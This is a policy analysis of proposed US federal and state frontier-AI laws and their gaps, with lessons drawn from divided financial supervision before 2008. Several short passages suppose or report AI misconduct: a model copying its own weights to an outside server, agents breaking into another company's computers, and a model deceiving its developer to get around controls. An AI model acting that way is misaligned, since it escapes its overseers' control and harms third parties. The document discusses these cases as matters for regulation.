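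The IVO would get access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at least every six months. It would cover models the developer uses internally as well as those it sells. If the IVO recommended changes, the developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether that response was adequate.

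Suppose staff discover that a model in internal use has copied its own weights to an outside server. Once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe this happened, it has 72 hours to tell the Under Secretary. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

Once the IVO has investigated and concluded that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. The bill sets no deadline for reaching that conclusion, so a slow or cautious verifier could take weeks without breaking the 72-hour rule.

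The Secretary could then issue a provisional order to suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Normally the developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip that step if the danger was too imminent to wait. The order would lapse within 45 days. To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed with a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing on the provisional order and challenge the final order in court, though the restrictions would normally stay in force during the lawsuit.

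The penalties give the developer a much stronger incentive to obey an emergency order than to meet a reporting deadline. For most violations the maximum is $1 million a day, so this developer, whose revenue averages about $5.5 million a day, could afford to miss a deadline. Defying an emergency order costs up to $10 million a day for each violation, nearly twice its daily revenue, and anyone who does so wilfully risks up to ten years in prison.

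The bill also makes these orders the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Another improvised intervention on those grounds, like the one Bullock criticizes, would be unenforceable.

### The compute threshold

The developer in the example owes all these duties because one of its models took more than 10^26 operations to train. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year fell below that figure, including some that advanced the frontier. If the most capable models no longer need that much computing power, the central definition in the FRONTIER Act may already exclude much of what its sponsors want to regulate.

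How much it misses depends on whether a duty applies to the developer or to the model. If the developer in the example had trained all its models with 8 × 10^25 operations, it would not be a frontier developer and would have no duties under the bill, however large its revenue or capable its models.

A company that has trained even one model above the threshold stays a frontier developer afterwards. Anthropic would probably be in this position, since Kaplan wrote "most" rather than "all". Such a company would still have to publish a framework, hire an auditor and an IVO, and register if it worked on or operated a frontier model. But the framework has to cover only its frontier models, and the auditor checks compliance with the framework. The IVO would look at the company's wider governance and might notice a dangerous smaller model, but the bill doesn't expressly require it to assess one.

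The remaining duties depend on whether the model itself is above the threshold. A developer would not have to publish a report when releasing a new model below it. Nor would the developer have to report an incident if the model escaped its control or someone stole the weights. The Secretary could not issue an emergency order against the model unless it derived from a larger model already under an order. To deal with a dangerous model of this kind, the government would have to rely on the improvised powers that the bill is meant to replace.

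Developers can't get under the threshold by splitting up the training. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later applies another 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good outputs, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered. But the definition does not mention computing power used for a different model whose outputs serve as training data. A developer could arguably train one enormous model, use it to teach a much smaller one, and release only the smaller one without filing a report.

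Only Congress could fix this by lowering the threshold. The bill lets the Under Secretary only "increase" the computing and financial thresholds, and every two years the Under Secretary must consider whether an increase is warranted. The bill also tells the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, even though these are a reason to lower the computing threshold. If training became three times as efficient, a model that once took 1.5 × 10^26 operations would take 5 × 10^25 and drop out of coverage with its abilities unchanged.

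The sponsors presumably feared that as computing got cheaper, rules meant for a few giants would eventually cover ordinary companies. That worry is fair, but the revenue and spending tests already protect small companies from the expensive duties. A simple fix would be to let the Under Secretary lower the computing threshold as well as raise it.

A larger fix would be to drop the computing threshold and regulate models by what they can do. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes hazard levels like those for nuclear facilities. Federal science, defence and health agencies would set these levels within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Riskier models would need stronger safeguards.

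A threshold based on capabilities is closer to what people worry about, but it depends on tests that the Institute for Security and Technology says do not exist. A developer can estimate how much computing a model will need before training starts, but may learn what the model can do only after building it. Until testing improves, a sensible law might use computing or spending to decide which companies must allow inspections, and capabilities to decide what those companies must do next.

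### Other gaps in the bill

The revenue test creates a gap unrelated to efficiency. A laboratory that raises $12 billion from investors, trains a model well above the threshold and sells almost nothing would fall into the lowest tier. It would have to report incidents, and the Secretary could order it to stop, but it would not need a safety framework, auditor or verifier, or have to send regular reports on internal use. The bill would thus impose its lightest duties on the kind of company that vendor rules can't reach. Basing the tiers on spending alone would close the gap.

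The bill also leaves unclear which incidents developers must report. It counts "loss of control" as a critical safety incident but doesn't define the term. If an agent broke into another company's computers while pursuing the task its developer gave it, some people would call that loss of control, but the developer's lawyers might say that staff could have shut the agent down at any moment. Subramanyam's wish for containment language suggests that at least one sponsor saw a need to be clearer.

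An IVO's advice is not clearly binding, either. Bullock complained that under the June draft a developer might satisfy the law by hiring an auditor and opening its records, then ignore the recommendations. The July bill requires the developer to explain its response, and the Under Secretary could write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. But the bill's list of punishable violations includes failing to respond and does not expressly include failing to make the correction. Short of an emergency order, the regulator has little power to make a developer fix a moderately dangerous model.

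The Secretary alone decides whether to use the emergency power. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need that official's agreement. A Secretary who thought the danger exaggerated could decline to act on an IVO's referral, because the bill requires the Secretary only to consider issuing an order.

### Two later proposals

On November 19, three other House members outlined the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), it would also require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers, with civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. The clearest difference is that states could pass stronger rules.

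Jacobs describes the proposal as "built to adapt as the technology changes". The bill's definition of a frontier model will be a good test of that claim, but the sponsors are still taking advice on the text and have not introduced it.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a law that also controls how fast companies advance. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported his call for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. By the end of November he had gone further, listing five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole.

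The FRONTIER Act already contains versions of the first two. It has nothing like the speed limit, which would make a company wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. The wait would give people time to find a flaw before it carried over to the next model. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted 14 days. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer start using a new model to build the next one immediately if the developer's own framework allowed it.

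Amodei's plan is an outline from an executive and has no bill number or committee. The second part of Parekh's *AI* points out that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. That change, coming shortly after the plan's release, may help a proposal that preserves state authority, but any law would still need the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

A federal statute also need not create a single federal regulator. After the Hugging Face breach, a bipartisan group introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. If Congress passed that bill and the FRONTIER Act unchanged, Homeland Security and Commerce would both claim the power to stop the same model, but under the FRONTIER Act only Commerce's claim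 would be valid when the danger was imminent. Congress would have to settle the conflict or leave it to the courts, possibly in the middle of an emergency.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that regulation comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Established companies may welcome rules that new competitors can't afford to follow, or they may help to write rules that demand little of them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says that Anthropic advocates regulation even when critics accuse it of capture.

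The complaint that regulation helps large companies by burdening their smaller rivals is fairly weak against the FRONTIER Act. A start-up whose models stay below the threshold would have no duties under it. One that crossed the threshold with $40 million in revenue would have to publish a report with each new model and disclose serious incidents, which would cost little compared with training. The costly duties begin at $1 billion in AI spending, and verification begins at $10 billion.

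The speed limit is harder to judge. A wait before using the best model for research would seem to set the leading company back most, because it has the best model to hold back. But Anthropic has accepted a wait of only 14 days while its rivals are free to carry on, and wants a much longer one once the law binds everyone. This behavior would fit a company that sincerely wanted the whole industry to slow down, but also one protecting its position.

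Sacks' critics can make a stronger case than he does for worrying about capture, because the companies already write most of the rules. In September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen other organizations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to Senate leaders asking Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards (ARI 2026). The groups share Sacks' suspicion that companies will shape the law to suit themselves, but conclude that Congress needs to pass a tougher statute.

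The FRONTIER Act partly accommodates them. A developer would still write its own framework and identify the risk thresholds it uses, drawing on widely accepted industry practice. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the framework. Those requirements could be demanding, or they could just describe what the big companies already do. An office with few staff and no testing methods of its own would probably have to borrow the companies' methods, so the missing $100 million may matter more for regulatory capture than anything Amodei has proposed.

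## The case for state laws and several enforcers

States have begun to regulate frontier AI without waiting for Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, the first American law on frontier models, in September 2025. New York followed that December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom called his state's law a blueprint for others and argued that California should shape policy beyond its borders, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework".

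Congress has borrowed from state law too. Bullock found that the June draft of the Great American AI Act took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's later comparison, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, shows that the draft also copied California's 15-day deadline for reporting serious incidents. A month later the FRONTIER Act set the deadline at 72 hours, as New York and Illinois had done. Its sponsors had several finished texts to compare, but no evidence yet of how the shorter deadline works, because neither the New York law nor the Illinois law had taken effect.

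State law also protects whistleblowers, which the FRONTIER Act does not do. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing employees who manage serious risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if the company has broken no law. The danger can come from a general-purpose model of any size, so the protection extends to reports about models below the 10^26 threshold, which the rest of the law does not cover.

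Supporters of several enforcers also worry that a single regulator may refuse to act. The CFPB's retreat shows how quickly that can happen. A state with its own law and lawyers can bring a case without federal permission. In August 2012, New York's financial regulator accused the British bank Standard Chartered of hiding transactions with Iranian clients and threatened to revoke its New York licence. The bank agreed to pay $340 million about a week later, while federal agencies were still investigating.

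Similarly, if a Commerce Secretary declined to act on a verifier's warning about AI, a state attorney general might still go to court. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack (*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

### Three laws compared

The three state laws cover the same companies. They define a frontier developer by the same training threshold as the FRONTIER Act, and a large frontier developer as one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The table is based on the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

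| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Every frontier developer publishes | A report with each new model | Same | Same |
| Large developers also publish | A safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Same | Same, plus audit findings |
| Large developers tell the state privately | Risks from internal use, normally every three months | Same | Same |
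| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
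| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who sues for penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

New York deliberately made its RAISE Act similar to California's law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and she had already agreed on changes with the legislature. She signed those amendments in March 2026, and they brought the Act into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the two laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

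Illinois made the largest addition. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee can't depend on the result.

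Only California's law, SB 53, is in force so far, and some of its provisions don't start until 2027 (National Law Review). In February, a watchdog alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by breaking its own safety commitments when it released a coding model (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, and OpenAI denied departing from its own. The watchdog couldn't sue under SB 53 because only the Attorney General can sue for its penalties.

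The attack on Hugging Face exposed a bigger problem. When agents break into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the incident can easily fall outside all three states' reporting rules. The states count the theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, as a reportable incident only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. They also cover harm from a catastrophe, on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

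Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, now seems to agree that it is too weak. In August the company asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), saying it should "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The June federal draft, which was copied from SB 53, had already improved on it by dropping the requirement of actual harm.

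The penalties also have a gap. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but all three laws set penalties only for large ones. The laboratory in the earlier example, which raises $12 billion from investors and sells almost nothing, would have to tell the state if it lost control of a model and somebody died. If it didn't, it would face no civil penalty under any of the three laws.

### The patchwork complaint

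Opponents of state AI laws say that fifty sets of rules would be hard to follow and would slow American companies in their race with China. In 2025 this argument nearly led to a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. When the idea came back that winter, the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) that the complaint about a patchwork of state laws "rings hollow".

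As evidence, they cite the makers of cars, toys, food and drugs, who all cope with local rules that have protected consumers. AI companies are among the most valuable in the world and already comply with European law, which is much more demanding than anything the states have passed. Sanders and Schneier add that states have the advantage of "speed and locality". States can try different rules, see which work and respond to what their residents want. If states cannot regulate AI, they argue, companies will lobby Washington while state representatives can do nothing for their constituents.

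Cars and drugs are poor precedents for state laws on frontier models, because in both industries the federal government takes charge of how companies design the product. States decide who may sell cars and which pharmacists may dispense medicines, but they generally can't write their own crash standards where a federal one exists, and only the FDA can approve a new drug. The EU is a better comparison, since a company that can satisfy its AI Act can presumably also meet New York's 72-hour deadline.

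Speed is also a good argument for state laws, at least when it comes to passing them. The governors of New York and Illinois signed their states' laws in the time Congress took to produce drafts, though the audit, the most ambitious part of the Illinois law, won't begin until 2028. Local differences are a weaker argument. People in different states may well want different rules for AI in schools or policing, but stolen model weights are equally dangerous in every state.

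For frontier models, the best answer to the complaint is that the state laws are very similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and in effect a national standard, because developers will offer their models in all three states. Levi and colleagues, however, describe an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws. A company could satisfy the main duties by writing one framework, reporting serious incidents within 72 hours and hiring an auditor from 2028. It would still have to file separate reports, because the states may accept an equivalent federal report but have no provision for accepting one another's.

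Weinberg, however, argues in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that independent bodies produce independent ideas and cover ground that a single regulator never would. When three states copy one definition of a serious incident, all three miss the same kind of attack. The audit and the shorter deadline are real experiments, but the rest of the text gives companies consistency by giving up the variety that Weinberg, Sanders and Schneier value. Having several enforcers of the same law may still help, since one may act when another won't, but none of them can enforce a duty that the shared text leaves out.

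### A bank regulator for frontier AI

In California and Illinois, incident reports go to the state's emergency-management agency. New York chose its Department of Financial Services (DFS), which licenses and examines state-chartered banks, insurers and cryptocurrency firms. DFS has twice written detailed rules for a technology before most other regulators did.

In 2017 New York's financial regulator issued a cybersecurity rule for the companies it licenses. Each company had to appoint a head of security, test its defences, check its suppliers' security and report serious breaches within 72 hours. A senior officer or the board had to certify compliance every year. The rule also applied to out-of-state insurers that sold policies in New York. A company that runs a single computer network has little reason to secure only the part that serves New Yorkers.

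Other regulators then copied it. Later in 2017, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners published a model law for the states, with a note that a company following New York's rule would also comply with the model. More than twenty states have adopted versions of it. In 2019, the Federal Trade Commission proposed stricter security rules for mortgage brokers, payday lenders and other non-bank firms, and based them largely on New York's rule and the model law. DFS did not file its first case under the New York rule until July 2020, more than three years after the rule took effect.

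The cryptocurrency licence, which DFS introduced in 2015, had more mixed results. A company that wanted to exchange or hold digital currency for New Yorkers had to get the department's approval, hold enough capital to absorb losses, maintain controls against money laundering and undergo regular examinations. Several exchanges, including Kraken, stopped serving New York instead. Most states did not copy the licence, at least for several years. The licence protected New Yorkers in some cases. The exchange FTX did not have one and was not serving New Yorkers when it collapsed in 2022, but New York's rule did not protect FTX's customers elsewhere.

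DFS had far more influence over the companies that stayed. In February 2023 it ordered Paxos, a New York trust company, to stop issuing a Binance-branded digital token worth one dollar. Customers around the world held about $16 billion of the token, and Paxos stopped issuing it everywhere. DFS could do this because Paxos needed the department's permission to operate.

A frontier safety framework resembles the cybersecurity rule more than the cryptocurrency licence. A developer is unlikely to keep one set of safeguards for New York and another for everybody else, and complying with the RAISE Act costs too little to make leaving the state attractive. The Act lets DFS make rules to implement it and consider further reporting duties, such as reporting what a developer did after an incident. If DFS writes a sensible rule on what a framework must contain, other states and perhaps Congress may well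 copy it.

But DFS would lack the power it had over Paxos. The RAISE Act forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners, its offices and the people to contact. The Act doesn't let DFS refuse a filing on the ground that a model is dangerous, and it gives DFS no express right to send examiners into a developer. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees, and even the smallest company that counts as a large developer takes in about $1,000 a minute.

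### Limits on what states can do

Bullock doubts that states can do this work well even with good laws. He thinks the Illinois government at its best has only a small fraction of the capacity for complex interstate regulation that the federal government has at its worst. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and to have "demonstrated competence", but the law gives no agency explicit power to define those phrases for frontier models. These vague standards are a serious weakness because developers will choose and pay their own auditors.

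California's agencies have little more room to make rules. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services write regulations that recognize equivalent federal reporting rules. Another state department must review the definitions of a frontier model and developer every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York is the exception, with broad power to make rules.

New York also funds the work by dividing the full cost of administering the Act among large developers, and the Illinois text contains a similar fee. The FRONTIER Act would collect only enough to cover registration, so on paper the New York office has a more dependable source of money than the federal one would have. Money doesn't guarantee that skilled engineers will want to work there, and a few dozen specialists in New York could not replace the national security agencies. But a small office with a budget may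 do more than a large department that has no money for the task or doesn't want to do it.

Thin compliance is harder to fix, because the laws partly encourage it. A large developer must follow its own framework, so more specific promises give an attorney general more chances to find a violation. xAI's framework is brief and general, which is sensible as a legal strategy but makes it a poor safety document. Such a framework would also give an auditor very little to check.

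New York's wording may help, because it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois ask how it "approaches" each one. DFS could write a rule explaining how much detail it expects, and the New York Attorney General could sue a company that published less. Bullock accepts that the rulemaking power could in theory strengthen the law, but warns that practical and constitutional limits may stop a New York financial regulator from supervising California software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could.

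The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states, and courts have inferred from this that a state may not discriminate against businesses elsewhere or burden interstate trade too heavily. States still have a good deal of freedom. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the farms it affected were in other states. By the same reasoning, New York could probably require safety documents for any model that a company sells to New Yorkers. Its position is much weaker if the company sells nothing there.

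The three laws also give enforcers limited remedies. None expressly lets an official halt a dangerous model, and a $1 million fine is less than a day's revenue for any large developer. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that state penalties could still add up, because the laws don't clearly cap a continuing violation at $1 million a day. An attorney general might count several violations on the same day, if a court agreed.

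These limits matter most for models that a developer trains and uses internally. The RAISE Act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. It would probably cover an unreleased model if engineers in a Manhattan office used it every day. If the model were developed and used only in a San Francisco laboratory, the Act would not apply, and Illinois would have only a weak claim to oversee the model. Only California would then have a secure basis for acting, and its law has the longest reporting deadline, no audit requirement and the lowest maximum penalty for repeat violations.

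## How divided financial regulation left risks unsupervised before 2008

Before 2008, each US financial supervisor answered for its own part of the system, much as every proposal for overseeing frontier AI leaves part of the job to someone else. In January 2009, during the crisis, GAO called the regulatory system a "fragmented and complex arrangement" that had not kept pace with markets.

Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to explain the causes of the 2008 crisis. In its 2011 report, the majority blamed regulators for gaps in oversight, but also said they had "ample power in many arenas" and chose not to use it. Congress can supply a missing power by passing a law, but it is much harder to make an agency use the powers it already has.

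### AIG's swaps

American International Group (AIG) was one of the world's largest insurers, with about $1 trillion in assets at the end of 2007. Much of its trouble came from a subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, which sold credit default swaps. The seller of a swap collects a regular fee and promises to pay the buyer if a loan or bond defaults. A swap is a lot like insurance, except that the buyer need not own the loan or bond.

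Suppose a bank holds $100 million of securities backed by home loans and pays AIG a small fee to cover the loss if the securities default. Many of AIG's contracts also required it to hand over cash as collateral when the market price of the securities fell or when rating agencies lowered AIG's credit rating. If the bank's securities dropped to $80 million, AIG might immediately owe $20 million in collateral, even though nobody had defaulted.

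AIG thought defaults so unlikely that it set aside no capital to cover them. It wrote most of the swaps between 2003 and 2005, then stopped because lenders' standards were slipping. By then it had about $80 billion of them. The Commission found that senior managers did not know the terms or risks of AIG's $79 billion derivatives exposure to mortgage-related securities (quoted in ThinkAdvisor, 2011).

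A state insurance regulator would have made AIG hold reserves against its swaps, and a derivatives regulator might have demanded collateral at the start, but Congress had ruled out both. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 put most swaps between large, sophisticated parties outside the CFTC's authority and left the SEC with little more than the power to pursue fraud. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the deregulation also barred state insurance supervisors from regulating AIG's swaps.

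That left supervision of the company itself. The federal Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) oversaw the whole group because AIG owned a small savings bank, or thrift. The thrift had $1.1 billion in assets, about a thousandth of the group's total. In *Statement of Michael E. Finn* (2010), one of the agency's regional directors told a congressional panel that the law was meant to protect the thrift and its depositors, not the wider economy. He added that other supervisors, in more than 100 countries, covered about 85 percent of AIG.

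This defence is only partly convincing. By Finn's own account, the OTS had authority to examine the parent and its subsidiaries, and from 2004 it reviewed Financial Products more than once. It had also persuaded the European Union to accept it as the group-wide supervisor that European law required AIG to have. But John Reich, a former director of the agency, compared its position to that of "a gnat on an elephant", and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's chapter on AIG, *September 2008*, describes how little it used its authority. The OTS looked briefly at the swaps in July 2007, judged the risk too small to measure and postponed a closer review. It began that review ten days before AIG went to the Federal Reserve for a rescue, and finished it more than a month after the rescue.

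So no regulator had real power over the product, and the company's regulator was too small to supervise it and thought its job was to protect the thrift.

### What AIG's supervisors told each other

AIG also lost money through its life insurers, which state departments did supervise. The insurers lent bonds to banks and brokers in exchange for cash, usually for a month at a time. An AIG unit invested the cash, and by the end of 2007 it had put 65 percent of it into securities that would lose value if house prices fell. Whenever a borrower returned the bonds, AIG had to give back the cash. McDonald and Paulson (2015) estimate in *AIG in Hindsight* that AIG lost at least $21 billion this way, compared with more than $30 billion on the swaps.

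State examiners found the losses in AIG's securities lending programme in the autumn of 2007, but AIG had shrunk the programme by only a quarter by the following September, when the company collapsed. A lack of regulators therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole collapse. The Commission argued that insurance rules would have stopped AIG from selling the swaps so recklessly. That may be right, but Ambac and MBIA, specialist bond insurers under state supervision, guaranteed similar securities and also lost billions.

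A promise by AIG's parent company to cover up to $5 billion of lending losses partly reassured the state regulators. But the parent had also guaranteed all of Financial Products' obligations. A fall in house prices would bring both promises due at the same time, and no supervisor was calculating how much the parent might owe in total.

They had a chance to do so in November 2007, when the OTS held a meeting of AIG's supervisors. The table shows what three of them knew around that time. It draws mainly on *Financial Crisis* (2011), GAO's review of the rescue.

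| Supervisor | What it knew | What it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Lead state regulator for AIG's life insurers | Losses in the lending programme, about $1 billion so far | The OTS's doubts about the swaps |
| OTS | The lending losses, which the state regulator mentioned privately, and doubts about how AIG valued the assets behind its swaps | How much the swaps could cost AIG |
| Federal Reserve, which did not supervise AIG | Market reports of mortgage losses | Anything the other two had found |

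GAO found that neither the OTS nor the states told the Federal Reserve about AIG's problems before the summer of 2008. The New York Fed's staff planned in May to seek a meeting with the OTS, but the meeting did not take place until August 11. The OTS told them it was "generally comfortable" with AIG's supply of cash. The Federal Reserve, the only agency that could lend AIG enough money to survive, was following the company mostly through public information.

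An earlier warning might not have saved AIG. AIG says it had publicly disclosed its lending losses by the third quarter of 2007, so a determined outsider could have seen some of the danger. But GAO's lessons from the episode include seeking private money sooner, which is much easier with months to do it than in one weekend.

On September 15, 2008, rating agencies cut AIG's credit rating, and the company suddenly needed another $20 billion. The next day the Federal Reserve approved a loan of up to $85 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG* reports that the government eventually committed $182.3 billion, of which AIG had at most $141.8 billion at any one time. The government got back about $23.1 billion more than it paid out, but this cash figure leaves out the full economic cost, such as the risk taxpayers took.

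### The Federal Reserve's unused mortgage power

The Federal Reserve had the power to regulate mortgage lending well before 2008. In 1994 Congress passed the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act (HOEPA) after hearing that lenders were selling ruinous loans to elderly and poor homeowners. As Federal Reserve History's *Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994* (2024) explains, the Act banned certain terms in the most expensive loans and directed the Federal Reserve to prohibit mortgage lending that it found unfair, deceptive or abusive. The Federal Reserve's rules would apply to all mortgage lenders, including companies it did not supervise.

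The ban on risky terms applied only to refinancing and home-improvement loans whose interest rate was at least ten percentage points above the yield on comparable government debt or whose fees were very high. In December 2001 the Federal Reserve lowered the interest-rate threshold to eight points, the lowest the law allowed. It also began counting the premium for a much-criticised type of insurance as part of a loan's cost, and lenders largely stopped selling that insurance.

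The Federal Reserve expected these changes to raise the law's coverage from 9 percent to 26 percent of subprime loans (loans to borrowers with weak credit), according to National Mortgage News. In 2005 the law covered about 36,000 loans, less than half of 1 percent of that year's refinancing and home-improvement loans. That share isn't directly comparable with the Federal Reserve's forecast, but subprime loans made up about a fifth of new mortgages that year, so covering a quarter of them would have put the figure nearer 5 percent.

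Most subprime loans cost less than the threshold, and some lenders charged fees that the official calculation left out. Congress had designed the threshold to cover the worst loans of the early 1990s, and it missed the dangerous loans of 2005. The threshold of 10^26 operations for frontier models already seems to be going out of date in the same way.

But that interest-rate threshold didn't limit the Federal Reserve's broader power to ban unfair lending. In July 2008, after holding this power for 14 years, the Federal Reserve changed its mind about it and used it to issue a rule meant to cover the whole subprime market. The rule required lenders to check that borrowers could repay, but by then the subprime market had already shrunk dramatically.

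Federal Reserve officials had given several reasons for waiting to write new lending rules. They feared cutting off credit to people who had always struggled to get it, and they expected bad lenders to find a way around any list of forbidden practices. They also doubted that anyone would enforce new rules, since many of the big subprime lenders were not banks and had no regular examiners. In May 2007, under pressure from Senator Christopher Dodd, the Federal Reserve still described its authority as "discretionary" (Inside Mortgage Finance, *Fed Avoids Debate with Dodd but Says HOEPA Power is Discretionary*, 2007).

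The worry about enforcement is the best of these reasons, and it does come from divided authority, because Congress had let one agency write rules for every lender without making sure that each one had an examiner. But the guidance that officials preferred to a rule would have reached only the institutions they supervised. The Federal Reserve issued its July 2008 rule despite the same enforcement problem.

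The Commission called this failure "pivotal", because no other body had the power to set prudent standards for all mortgage lending. States had their own lending laws, but federal agencies stopped them from applying some of these laws to federally chartered lenders. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006, had shared his colleagues' doubts and thought HOEPA far from ideal, but he later concluded that it was "probably the best method then available".

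### Voluntary supervision of investment banks

Before 2008 the United States had five large independent investment banks: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. The SEC regulated their broker-dealers, but no agency had the power to supervise their parent companies without the firms' consent. The European rule that required AIG to have a group-wide supervisor also affected these firms, which had no such supervisor and wanted to keep doing business in Europe.

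In 2004 the SEC offered to be that supervisor. A firm that joined its Consolidated Supervised Entities programme let the SEC examine the parent company and its affiliates. In return, the firm could use its own mathematical models to calculate how much capital its broker-dealer had to hold. All five firms joined, and each remained free to leave.

The big investment banks had very little capital for their size, and they borrowed heavily through loans they had to renew every night. In March 2008 lenders lost confidence in Bear Stearns and it collapsed, days after the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, had expressed "comfort about the capital cushions" at these firms. In September Lehman went bankrupt, Merrill agreed to sell itself to Bank of America, and Goldman and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve.

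On September 23 Cox told the Senate Banking Committee that voluntary regulation didn't work, as InvestmentNews' *Cox* (2008) reported. Three days later he closed the programme, which no longer had any independent investment banks to supervise. In a statement the SEC published, he said the firms' freedom to withdraw had "diminished the perceived mandate" of the programme and made it less effective.

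Cox had a motive to blame the law, because the SEC's inspector general had just criticized the agency's poor oversight of Bear Stearns, as American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report* describes. SEC staff had noticed the firm's heavy borrowing and its concentration in mortgage securities but had not made it reduce either. Cox replied that such findings ultimately came from the SEC's lack of specific legal authority. The Commission disagreed and concluded that the SEC could have required more capital and halted risky practices.

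Both may have been right. The SEC could have threatened to take away a firm's favourable capital treatment. But if it had expelled Bear Stearns from its supervision programme, it could no longer have monitored the parent company and would probably have frightened the firm's lenders. A supervisor has little leverage when its main threat is to stop supervising, especially if the firm is already in trouble.

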